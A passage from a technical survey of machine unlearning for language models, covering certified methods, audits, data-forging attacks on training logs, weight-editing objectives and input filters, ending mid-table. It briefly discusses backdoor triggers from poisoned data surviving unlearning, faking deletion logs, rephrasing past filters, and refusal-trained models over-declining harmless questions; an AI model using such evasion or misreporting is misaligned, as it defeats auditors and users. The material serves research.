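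That result depends on a second change, which weakens the certificate. The guarantee for standard noisy fine-tuning has to hold from any starting weights, including random ones. Dolgova and Stich argue that such a guarantee can't deliver a good model faster than retraining does. If it did, the company could run the same steps from random weights and get a model almost as good, which would be a faster way to retrain. This argument also casts doubt on the savings that Koloskova and colleagues report. A random network given the same noisy steps and fine-tuning should have reached 40% about as quickly, so the old model may have contributed little.

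Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst case with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. They estimate it from ten pairs of training runs, each pair consisting of one run with the deleted data and one without. If the estimate is too low, the stated $\varepsilon$ is too low as well, though they show how to recompute $\varepsilon$ later without repeating the unlearning. The estimate also requires twenty training runs, even though the method is meant to avoid a single retraining. A company could reuse the estimate for many similar requests, but it would need a new one whenever the kind of request changed substantially.

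*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the amount of noise to the example being removed, since a typical example needs less noise than an unusual one. For models trained with noise, it achieves a full certificate only for ridge regression, a linear model trained with squared loss and a penalty on large weights. Its experiments train only the last, linear layer of a network.

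### Auditing the certificates

A proof applies to an algorithm under stated conditions, which a real model may not meet. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) built a test for such failures. They set aside several batches of data, train a model that also uses a random half of them, and then unlearn that half. An auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches were used in training. After perfect unlearning, the auditor could do no better than chance. A formula converts the auditor's success over many runs into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, with 95% confidence.

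The audit included a method that combines a Newton-type step with noise. Its certificate is proved only for convex losses, so the proof does not cover the neural network trained on CIFAR-100, where the audit found a lower bound of 142.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, which has no certificate, had a lower bound of 81.5.

Noisy fine-tuning passed the audit with bounds near zero, but this is weak evidence. Two of the three auditors had helped develop the method. The bound also stayed near zero when the auditors set the target $\varepsilon$ to 100,000, which makes the certificate worthless. They tested this method on only six large batches, because single examples had too little effect to detect, and six batches can be split into halves in only 20 ways. By their formula, even 100 perfect guesses in 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2. They audited the methods without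 certificates on 4,500 single examples, where much higher scores are possible, so the gap between methods with and without certificates partly reflects the test. The audit also assumes that $\delta$ is zero, but the certificates do not.

In simple convex problems the bounds came much closer to the certified values. But auditing large models this way takes a prohibitive amount of computation. The audit of noisy fine-tuning needed 50 rounds of training and unlearning for each of the 20 possible halves, or 1,000 in total, before the 100 runs that counted toward the result. The auditors tested only one language model, a small network that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time, and they tried only uncertified methods on it.

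## Whether a retrained model is the right standard

A certificate of closeness to the retrained reference is only worth having if that is the right model to be close to. The argument for it runs like this:

1. To forget data is to end up as if training had never included them.
2. Training on the retain set alone produces a model in exactly that condition.
3. So the closer a model is to the retrained reference, the more fully it has forgotten.

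### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) challenged the inference that a model close to a retrained one has forgotten the data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* compares training to building a Lego castle from bricks lent by friends. If one friend wants his brick back, the builder can leave the castle alone and hand over an identical unused brick that another friend lent. A builder who paints well can do this for any brick by making a spare one look like it. The paper calls the equivalent trick in machine learning forging.

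Suppose the company keeps a log of its training run, listing the weights after each step and the batch of examples used in that step. An auditor can check the log by redoing steps and comparing the results, allowing for small rounding differences. To pretend that it never used the parish newsletter, the company can do the following:

1. Find every step whose batch contained the newsletter.
2. Draw many replacement batches at random from the rest of the data.
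3. Compute where each replacement would have moved the weights, and keep the one that lands closest to the weights in the log.
4. Write that batch into the log in place of the real one.

The model stays exactly as it was, but the log now describes a training run without the newsletter.

Good replacements exist because each step uses the average gradient of a batch. If the gradients of single examples have total variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ examples typically lies about $\sigma/\sqrt{b}$ from the overall mean, so the average gradients of two large batches are usually close to each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that as batches grow, the chance that one dataset can forge another from the same source approaches 1, for any tolerance above zero.

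The forgery was tested on LeNet-5, a small network trained on the MNIST digits. With batches of 1,000 images, a forged training step, computed on replacement images, ended about $10^{-6}$ from the real one. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when the replacements came from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset. This suggests that a company could pretend to have deleted most of its data.

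Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of the training run can prove unlearning, and that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". A company can claim only that it ran a particular algorithm, and outsiders have to be able to check that it did. Thudi and colleagues also say that forging invalidates approximate unlearning, since an unchanged model can already count as one that never saw the data.

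That last claim goes too far. Forging refutes only the weak test of whether a given set of weights could have come from retraining. The definitions of exact and certified unlearning compare probabilities. An unchanged model meets the exact definition only if training with the newsletter produces every possible model as often as training without it. Thudi and colleagues answer that a company could choose its batches so that the probabilities match, but that would change the training procedure specified in the definition. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, and ask that someone verify that the company ran the certified algorithm. Bourtoule and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the forging paper, had already said that the evidence must come from the procedure.

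Duplicate documents raise a separate problem. If the training data contain two copies of the newsletter and the company has to delete one, it can't leave the model unchanged under the retraining standard. The original run used the text twice as often as a new run would, and models memorise repeated text more readily. But the retrained model would still learn the address from the other copy.

### How well forgeries survive an audit

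*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given training step. An auditor can check these conditions quickly on saved weights, and they held at every checkpoint in the paper's experiments. In a talk of the same title, Baluta suggested that courts could use the test to settle whether a company trained on an artist's work.

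The result assumes an auditor who accepts no error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that this is often unrealistic. Computers round numbers, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and training software changes the order of its additions from run to run. An auditor can get exactly the same weights only with the original hardware and software. Suliman and colleagues therefore measured forging errors and rounding errors on small networks, including a transformer with about 660,000 weights, to see whether forging errors are small enough to pass for rounding errors.

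| What the forger replaces | Number format | Forging error relative to rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | float32 or float16 | at least 10,000 times larger |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 (less precise) | about 100 times larger |
| One example in 2,000 | float32 | 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | about equal, or 10 times larger |

In the averaging argument, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so making it 10,000 times smaller by enlarging the batch would take a batch 100 million times as large. This helps to explain why forgers do so badly with whole batches.

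A request to delete one document is closer to the bottom row, and developers commonly train language models in bfloat16. How hard forging is there depends on how well the model already fits the example. An example it fits well has a small gradient, so another well-fitted example can replace it, but early in training the gradients are large and good substitutes are rare. If a classifier is trained on each image in every pass, the forger must fake the early steps too. For a language model trained on the newsletter only once, the forger has just one step to fake, though the text is new to the model at that step.

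The auditor also has to decide how much error to accept. For LeNet on MNIST, Suliman and colleagues found rounding errors of about $10^{-8}$ when they repeated a run on the same graphics processor, but up to $10^{-6}$ when they used a different one. A limit of $10^{-8}$ would reject an honest company that had trained on other hardware, while raising it to $10^{-6}$ would let through the smallest errors that Thudi and colleagues reported.

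A forger who found a batch with exactly the same gradient would avoid this problem. Suliman and colleagues prove that this is impossible for batches of one example in fully connected networks, the simplest kind. For larger batches, they prove that infinitely many matches can exist if the first layer has fewer units than the batch has examples and pixels may take any value. Real images allow only 256 values per pixel, and nobody knows an efficient way to find a match within that limit. They conjecture that finding one is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that a randomly drawn example will almost never work as a forgery, but still calls forging a serious threat because someone could engineer an example that does. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its training without revealing the data, and adds defences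 against two published attacks.

Forging is therefore a problem more for auditors than for the definition. It is still serious for large models, because an auditor who wants to know everything a model was trained on has to redo every training step. Suliman and colleagues doubt that this is possible for a large transformer trained on web-scale data.

### What a retrained model may still say

If the company deletes the forty documents and retrains, Brock may still not get what she wanted. If a local history website in the retain set also gives her address, the new model may answer "Hanne Brock lives at" just as the old one did. If no other document has the address, the model may make one up, and her visitors may go to a stranger's house.

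Yoon and colleagues reply that these complaints concern a different goal. They define unlearning as removing the forget set's influence on the model, which doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly or decline to answer. If the address is also in what they call "authorized data", a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it. If removing the forget set leaves the model without the information, wrong answers are expected. A company that wants its model to decline such questions has a policy about outputs, and should judge the model against that policy.

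This reply succeeds as a defence of the definition. A model that refuses every question about Brock may be safer than the retrained model, but it is not what training without the forty documents would have produced. The reply is also a significant concession, because Brock asked the company to forget a fact, not a list of documents. "Authorized" is too generous a word for a retain set that includes any document about her that the company's search missed.

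### Capabilities that came from the forget set

The standard can also demand more than people expect. Yoon and colleagues use "derived capability" to mean an ability that a model gained from the forget set and can apply well beyond the examples in it. They imagine a developer who, without permission, trains a new model on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. The new model gets better at mathematics in general, and the developer later has to make it unlearn the solutions.

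A developer could pass a test containing only the original questions by training the model to refuse them. But a model trained without the solutions would also do worse on new problems. Suppose the current model solves 60% of a set of new problems, and one retrained without the solutions would solve 45%. The unlearned model should then solve about 45%. If it solves 60%, it still benefits from the unauthorised data. If it solves 10%, it has lost ability it would have had without that data. Yoon and colleagues do not count a method that deliberately preserves the gain as unlearning, though it may be useful.

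This follows from the definition, and it is easier to accept when the derived ability is harmful. Someone who poisons a training set plants examples that make the model misbehave, for instance whenever a trigger phrase appears. Nobody would say that the model had forgotten those examples if the trigger still worked. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and others in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour, even when the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples. The same reasoning applies to the mathematics, although there the developer would like to keep the derived ability.

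The 45% is hard to find because many other documents in the training data also teach mathematics, and the effect of the solutions may depend on them. Without a retrained model, the developer can't tell how much of the ability to remove.

### When nobody can retrain

For the largest models, retraining may be out of the question, because of the cost or because the developer no longer has the full data and code. Critics therefore suggest a more practical criterion, for instance that the model no longer reveals the content in tests. Yoon and colleagues answer that a definition can be right even when it is hard to satisfy, and that substituting an easier goal hides what a developer is really promising. They don't ask everyone to retrain a frontier model. A developer should compare the altered model with the best available stand-in and state what that stand-in fails to capture. They suggest three:

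- a model that repeats only the fine-tuning stage, if the forget set came from there;
- a smaller model, retrained from scratch;
- the last checkpoint before training reached the forget set.

The first is a good substitute, but the others are much weaker for a case like Brock's. A small model may never have memorised the address, so its failure to produce it is weak evidence of what a large model would do. The last checkpoint before the first of the forty documents would probably come so early in training that the model had learned almost nothing about Brock or anything else.

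So the reply refutes the claim that the definition is wrong because retraining is infeasible, but it doesn't give developers a way to apply the definition to pretraining data. Xu and Strohmer (2025) argue in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* that an outsider who has only the released model can't compare it with a retrained one that nobody has seen, and has to rely on logs and other records that the company could fake.

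### Definitions without a retrained model

Xu and Strohmer propose a criterion that an auditor can check from the original data and the model's outputs. The auditor tosses a fair coin and draws an input from the retain set on heads, or from the original mixture of retained and forgotten data on tails. She runs it through the model and shows an observer only the output. The model satisfies $\varepsilon$-marginal unlearning if no output, or set of outputs, changes the observer's odds on heads or tails by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If some phrase appears in 1% of outputs after heads and in 1.05% after tails, seeing it changes the odds by a factor of 1.05, which is within the limit for $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

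Because this is hard to enforce for every possible output, they also give a version that limits the average amount of information the output carries about the coin. They tested this approach on tabular data and MNIST, and applied it to language models in a companion paper.

The average version is too easy to satisfy when the forget set is small. If Brock's forty documents are part of a collection of a billion, a tails draw comes from the retain set 99.999996% of the time. The output then reveals almost nothing about the coin on average, even if the model recites her address every time it gets one of her documents. The limit would have to be extraordinarily low to detect this. The strict version would detect it, since an address that appears only after tails reveals how the coin landed. But the strict version might also fail a model retrained without her documents. When such a model continues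 a review of Brock's novels, it will probably repeat her name from the review, and if no retained document mentions her, the name reveals the coin too.

Xu and Strohmer connect their criterion to retraining by proving that if the altered and retrained models both predict well on the retain set, and the altered model passes the audit, the two produce a similar overall mix of outputs on the original data, apart from a term that depends on how the retrained model treats the forgotten inputs. The two models can still give different answers to any one question about Brock.

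Cryptographers have defined deletion for whole systems, of which a trained model may be only one part. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, define it by comparing a real world, in which a person sends data to a company and later has them deleted, with an ideal world in which the person never sent anything. Any given combination of the company's memory and what the rest of the world has seen must be almost equally likely in both. This covers traces that a definition about weights would miss, such as the gap left when a company erases one of several files stored side by side, which shows how large the file was.

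The drawback is that the company can't show the data to anyone before the deletion, because other people would remember something that never happened in the ideal world. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, point out that no public bulletin board could comply. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, drop the secrecy requirement, but Cohen and colleagues find the resulting definition too weak, because some services could satisfy it without deleting anything meaningful.

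Their own definition, deletion-as-control, lets the company use a person's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, the company's memory may depend on her data only through the effects the data has already had on other people. The check is to replay everyone else's messages to the company without her. The company's actual memory after deletion must be a plausible result of that replay. If Bob copied Alice's post before she deleted it, the company may keep his copy, because it is among the messages that Bob sent.

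Under this definition, a company that trains with differential privacy and then deletes the dataset can ignore later deletion requests. It could keep the same model even if everyone in the dataset asked to leave, whereas under the retraining standard it would eventually have no data to train on. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) also departs from the retraining standard, but it asks for more protection. It shows that under its guarantee, deleted records are private only if the company also protects the remaining ones, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.

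None of these definitions can stop a company from lying about what it deleted. Garg and colleagues note that a company cannot in general prove that it deleted something, because it could always have kept a secret copy. The two cryptographic definitions also fit Brock's case badly, because they concern data that a person gave the company herself, and Brock's address came from a parish newsletter. In Cohen and colleagues' replay, the newsletter would count as a message from somebody else, so the company could keep it.

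## Editing a language model's weights without a proof

Certified methods don't yet reach large language models, so a company that wants to change one usually fine-tunes it and tests the result. This is weight editing, which is approximate unlearning without a mathematical bound. Most methods share a recipe, which Xu and colleagues write as a loss with two main terms:

$$L(\theta) = \lambda_f\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda_r\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

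Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The forget term falls as the model moves away from the unwanted content, the retain term rises if the model gets worse at other things, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

The retain term is usually the ordinary next-token loss on a sample of the retain set. Some methods instead penalise changes in the model's predictions on that sample. This keeps the edited model close to the original model, which was trained on the parish newsletter, rather than to the retrained reference.

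If no retained document gives Hanne Brock's address, the retrained reference would probably generate a made-up one, unless its developer had trained it to respond "I don't know". Either way, it would write fluently and perform about as well as the original model on everything else.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. Its forget term is the average log-probability of the unwanted text:

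$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $y$ is the text to forget and $x$ is whatever comes before it. Minimising this makes $y$ less probable. Jang and colleagues used this method in their 2022 work on forgetting token sequences.

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. Each update pushes a token's score by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This push shrinks as the model learns the token in ordinary training, but grows as the model forgets it in gradient ascent. At $p = 0.99$ the push is only 0.01, so forgetting starts slowly, but at $p = 0.001$ it is 0.999 and stays near 1 from then on. The logarithm of $p$ has no lowest value, so the weights keep changing long after the address has become improbable.

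In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented writers, with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. When the model had to forget two writers, it came closest to a retrained model after six steps and then deteriorated drastically, which they call catastrophic collapse. With ten or twenty writers, it never came close enough to count as meaningful forgetting. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from case to case, and they could not identify a pattern.

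The damage can leave a model far worse at predicting text than if it guessed evenly among all tokens. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, report an experiment on a model with 2.7 billion weights in which perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reached about $10^{71}$. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would score 50,000.

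Much of the harm comes from penalizing words unrelated to the target. Eldan and Russinovich describe a passage where Harry Potter introduces himself with "My name is". Penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" there mostly makes it unlearn the meaning of "my name is". The parish newsletter is also mostly ordinary English about harvest suppers and church roofs, and gradient ascent would make all of it less probable.

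They also point out that lowering the probability of one answer promotes the runner-up. If a model gives "Ron" and "Hermione" similar probabilities as Harry's best friend, lowering the probability of "Ron" makes it output "Hermione". If the company stops early, its model might output "Hanne Brock lives at 11 Mill Lane" when she lives at number 9, which is close enough for visitors to find her. If it stops late, the model might output "Hanne Brock lives at at at the". The retrained reference would produce either output only by luck.

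Adding a retain term gives a method called gradient difference. This helps, but *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) still found a significant loss of general ability on TOFU, and traced it to the gradient ascent term. One reason is that the two terms' gradients can differ greatly in length. NGDiff, a 2025 method, scales both to the same length before combining them. Shankar and colleagues report that this left a Llama 2 model with 40% higher utility (TOFU's score for general ability) than ordinary gradient difference did, with comparable forgetting.

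Shankar and colleagues reject the usual justification for gradient ascent, which is that it undoes training. Their reason is that each training step depends on the ones before it. Applying gradient ascent to the newsletter now would therefore make new changes to the weights rather than reverse the original ones.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation, or NPO, to slow the collapse. It adapts a technique for training models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats the forget set as a collection of rejected answers and does without preferred ones. If $p_0$ is the original model's probability, its forget term is

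$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of plain ascent, multiplied for each example by a weight

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta + 1}, \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

At the start $r$ is 1, so $W$ is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the weight drops to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable, so that example then has little further effect on training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.77 at a hundredth of the original probability, so NPO with a small $\beta$ behaves much like plain gradient ascent.

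Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the distance the weights move grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Taking ten times as many steps therefore moves the weights ten times as far under gradient ascent, while under NPO it eventually adds only a fixed distance.

On TOFU, the researchers counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test found no clear difference (a p-value above 0.05) between the edited and retrained models' answers about the forgotten writers. NPO and its variants were the only methods to pass when the model had to forget 5% of the writers. At 10%, NPO with a retain term was the only one to pass while keeping most of the model's general ability. After the researchers tuned the retain term, this method also passed at 50% and 90%, with a utility score above 0.55 out of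 1. A pass doesn't prove that the two models are the same, and it is the weakest evidence at 1%, where there are only forty questions to compare.

The retain term protected other abilities and also affected forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, forgetting improved, but it worsened again between 2 and 5. They suspect that the retain term preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, which is roughly what retraining would do. TOFU makes this easy because its retain set contains questions in the same format about the other invented writers. For Brock, the company would have to gather comparable text, such as other newsletters and interviews with other authors.

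If that worked, the edited model might output "Hanne Brock lives at 22 Station Road", which is wrong but fluent, and much like what the retrained reference would produce. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. Shankar and colleagues describe a "squeezing effect", in which some of the probability moves to paraphrases of the forgotten text. The company's model could stop giving the address as the newsletter printed it and instead output that Brock has the cottage beside the old mill, a detail the retrained reference would have no basis for producing.

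*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) measured the effect of each method's gradients and found that NPO, though gentler, removes the targeted data less strongly than plain gradient ascent.

### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO work on the model's output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads. It trains the model so that its activations on unwanted text move towards a fixed random direction, while those on other text stay as they were. With $M_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, $M_0(x)$ for those of the original model, $u$ for the random vector and $c$ for the strength of the push, the terms are

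$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|M_\theta(x) - M_0(x)\|^2$$

where $R$ is a sample of text to preserve. Later layers then receive activations that carry little usable information about the passage.

RMU comes from the project behind WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge. In an early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the researchers gave the model prompts that called it a novice or an expert in a topic such as penetration testing, took the difference between the two sets of activations, and pushed the model in the novice direction. They argued that this was more precise than using a generic direction, but the method that became standard uses a random one.

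In that early version, the company used a sample of texts on each subject in place of a forget set. The sample was research papers for biology and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cyber security. The researchers didn't train on the test questions, because they wanted the edit to cover the whole subject. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure that the gain in safety would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

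The choice of text to preserve determines what the edit damages. The WMDP researchers had collected harmless biology and computing texts to preserve, but the method worked better with Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, because material too close to the target let the model relearn what it was supposed to lose. Using Wikitext leaves subjects such as harmless virology with little protection, since they resemble the forget sample more than they resemble an average Wikipedia article. A broad test may not reveal this damage. Xu and colleagues report that RMU lowered a 7-billion-weight model's scores on WMDP's biology and cyber questions while largely preserving its score on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects.

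The company could use the forty documents as a sample of text about Brock. The edited model would probably give a vague or garbled reply when asked for her address, and it might do the same when asked about her novels or about another novelist from the same village. A retrained model would process the newsletter like any other, with ordinary activations. So even a model that satisfied RMU's forget term exactly would differ from the retrained reference, and a stronger push would increase the difference.

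Newer methods are designed to disturb less of the model. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for perturbing activations without regard to which features they encode, even though harmful and harmless knowledge overlap in those activations. It proposes a selective version. PISCES, which Xu and colleagues review, uses a separate network to find directions in the weights that correspond to a concept and edits only those. It damaged unrelated knowledge less than the methods it was compared with, but it can only remove concepts for which that network finds a clean direction.

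### Replacement training

Replacement training teaches the model to produce different text in place of what it should forget. The best-known case is Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment. For each token in the books, they estimated in two ways what a model that had never read the books would have predicted, then combined the two estimates.

1. They asked GPT-4 to list expressions peculiar to the books and to suggest ordinary substitutes. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Harry" became "Jon". The list grew to about 1,500 entries. The original model then read the books with the substitutes in place, and its predictions served as a first estimate.
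2. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to bring up Harry Potter. Any token that this "reinforced" copy scored higher than the first estimate did was probably a sign of the books, so they lowered its score.

In symbols, with $v$ for a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities,

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{substituted}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{substituted}})$$

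They set $\alpha$ to 5. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the original text, using the highest-scoring generic token as the correct answer at each position.

Suppose the company does this for Brock and replaces her name with "Anna Field". After "Anna Field lives on", the original model scores "Mill" at 6 and "a" at 5, because the rest of the newsletter still contains clues to Mill Lane. The reinforced copy, given the real name, scores "Mill" at 10 and "a" at 5. The generic score for "Mill" is $6 - 5 \times 4 = -14$, while "a" stays at 5. The company therefore trains its model to continue "Hanne Brock lives on" with "a", perhaps leading to "a farm outside the town", which a retrained model could easily produce too.

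Over 120 steps, the probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to zero. Eldan and Russinovich also wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and scored the completions for familiarity with the books. That score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Over those steps the model lost between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points on each of seven standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge. When they used the substitutes alone, reaching the same familiarity score lowered the test scores more.

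None of the seven tests covers children's fiction, so they couldn't detect harm close to the target. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) gives examples of such harm. The edited model's outputs included statements that J.K. Rowling did not write the series, that no series called "Harry Potter" existed, and that Chris Moriarty wrote *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. In the original paper's examples, the model's output describes Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director.

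The stated aim was to imitate a model trained without the books, not to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. Such a model would still have been trained on encyclopaedia articles and newspapers, so it could identify Rowling. By that standard, these answers show that the edit removed too much, and a few "leaks" that the researchers reported, such as naming Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools, were correct behaviour. The researchers warned that the method might erase more than its target, and suggested retraining the model on related material afterwards.

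They also expected it to work less well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names. Brock's views on the novel, unlike her address, are not distinctive enough for the method. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe a 2025 method that automates the preparation by having a language model write the synthetic training text. Its results in biosecurity and fiction were close to those from expert-chosen data, but Lizzo and Heck caution that such methods depend heavily on the quality of that text.

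### Training the model to say "I don't know"

The simplest replacement is an admission of ignorance. The company writes questions about Brock, pairs each with a refusal $s$ such as "I don't know", and trains in the ordinary way:

$$L_{\text{IDK}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in Q}\big[\log p_\theta(s \mid x)\big]$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions. The loss has a lowest value, so training doesn't run away as gradient ascent does. A variant trains on pairs, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true address as the rejected one. LUNAR, a 2025 method that Yoon and colleagues cite, instead steers the model's activations on the chosen questions towards the region where it normally expresses an inability to answer.

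On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained in these ways had a side effect: they tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions as well. The company's model might correctly decline to say where Brock lives but also decline to say where Shakespeare was born.

Training a model to refuse also gives a different result from retraining. On TOFU, a retrained model generally makes up an answer about a writer it has never encountered rather than refusing. Zhang and colleagues compared the two more directly in a small simulation with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, where they could compute the retrained model. Of six forgetting methods, only their version of refusal training, which taught the model to answer forgotten yes-or-no questions at random, didn't come close to the retrained model on the forgotten examples within 1,200 steps. The dispute over definitions includes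 whether refusal training should count as unlearning.

Asked for Brock's address, the edited model would answer "I don't know where Hanne Brock lives". A retrained chat model might give the same answer if it had been trained to respond that way when it lacks the information, but only the edited model would have been trained on the newsletter.

### What the objectives aim at

None of these losses contains the retrained reference itself, since the company doesn't have it. They differ in what stands in its place.

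| Method | What the company specifies | Model that the objective refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | A forget set | None, unless the retain term uses the original model |
| NPO | A forget set | The original model |
| RMU | A topic, through sample texts | The original model, in the retain term only |
| Replacement training | A body of text and its distinctive terms | An estimate of the retrained reference |
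| Refusal training | A behaviour, through questions to decline | None, or the original model in the paired variant |

The "reference model" in papers on NPO is $p_0$, which can still produce the address. NPO uses $p_0$ to measure how far an example's probability has already fallen, not as a model to imitate.

Of the five methods with a forget term, only replacement training tries to estimate what a retrained model would output, and the estimate's accuracy depends on its list of substitutes. Judging the results of the other four requires an actual retrained model, which may be too expensive to train. The goal is to match that model, so a lower score on the forgotten material is not always better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) measured how many words the answers on TOFU shared with the correct ones, and several established methods scored far below the retrained model because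 they mostly produced nonsense.

### Standing in 2026

How unlearning methods rank depends heavily on which scores are counted. Xu and colleagues discuss OpenUnlearning, a project that ran several methods on TOFU under matched conditions and combined scores for memorisation, privacy and general ability. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, ranked above RMU, which suppressed memorised text more strongly but lost more general ability. Gradient difference also suppressed the target strongly, but it did badly on privacy because it departed from the retrained model, and it moved ahead when the privacy score was left out.

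Some recent gains come from restricting the update instead of changing the loss. ReGLU, a method in Xu and colleagues' survey, trains only a small set of added weights and steers them away from directions that matter for retained text. Combined with gradient difference, it lowered average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cyber questions to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for a rival method. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The edited models kept at least 95% of their original MMLU score, a good result, though a model that scored 60% could still drop to 57%.

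Shankar and colleagues consider over-erasure a general fault of gradient ascent and gradient difference. These methods lower the probability of everything in the forget set, including what the retain set also supports. If one of the forty documents and a retained article both mention that Brock's novel won a prize, the reference model retrained without the forty documents would still learn this, but the edited model might lose it. A 2025 method called Forgetting-MarI penalises only the information that the forget set adds to the retain set. It also provides an upper bound on the forget set's remaining influence, which is unusual among methods for language models.

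Requests also arrive one after another. Xu and colleagues warn that later edits can bring back what earlier ones removed, and that damage to the model's other abilities can build up. After editing the model for Brock, the company would have to test for her address again each time it edited the model for somebody else. Shankar and colleagues, who cover work up to mid-2026, conclude that none of the methods they reviewed produces a model equivalent to a retrained one.

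## Output suppression by filters, prompts and decoding rules

A company can stop its chatbot from giving out Hanne Brock's address without changing the model's weights, because the model is only one part of the chatbot. Gray and Smith say such a system typically also includes a user interface, an interface for other developers' software (an API), and filters on what enters and leaves the model. When a user asks a question, the system can check the question, put instructions in front of it, alter the numbers that represent it, adjust the model's probabilities for each next token, and check the finished answer. Researchers have tried output suppression at each of these points.

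### Input filters

An input filter checks each question before it reaches the model. The filter can be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, or a second language model instructed to judge the question. If the filter flags a question, the system gives a stock reply or handles the question differently.

The company has to specify what the filter looks for. *ICCU* (2026) tested a filter of this kind on TOFU, the benchmark of invented writers, with deletion requests that accumulate over time. The filter's instructions listed the name of every writer covered by a request. A company that did this for real people would have to keep a list of everyone who had asked to be forgotten.

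Even an accurate filter can block mostly unrelated questions when its target is rare. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000,000 questions, of which 1,000 concern Brock, and the filter blocks 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 990 questions about her and misses 10. It also blocks 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only about 9% of the blocked questions concern Brock. If only ten of the million questions were about her, the filter would still block about 10,000 others.

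The ten misses matter too, because someone who wants the address can keep rephrasing the question. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who finds a kind of phrasing the filter handles badly may need far fewer.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* compared an input filter with RMU, the weight-editing method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics. The filter was an ordinary Llama2-7b model. It judged whether a question involved topics such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If a question on one of these topics was unsuitable, the system told the main model to give a random incorrect answer. The table gives percent accuracy on the WMDP questions about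 dangerous knowledge and on MMLU, the general exam.

| Test | Original model | RMU | Input filter |
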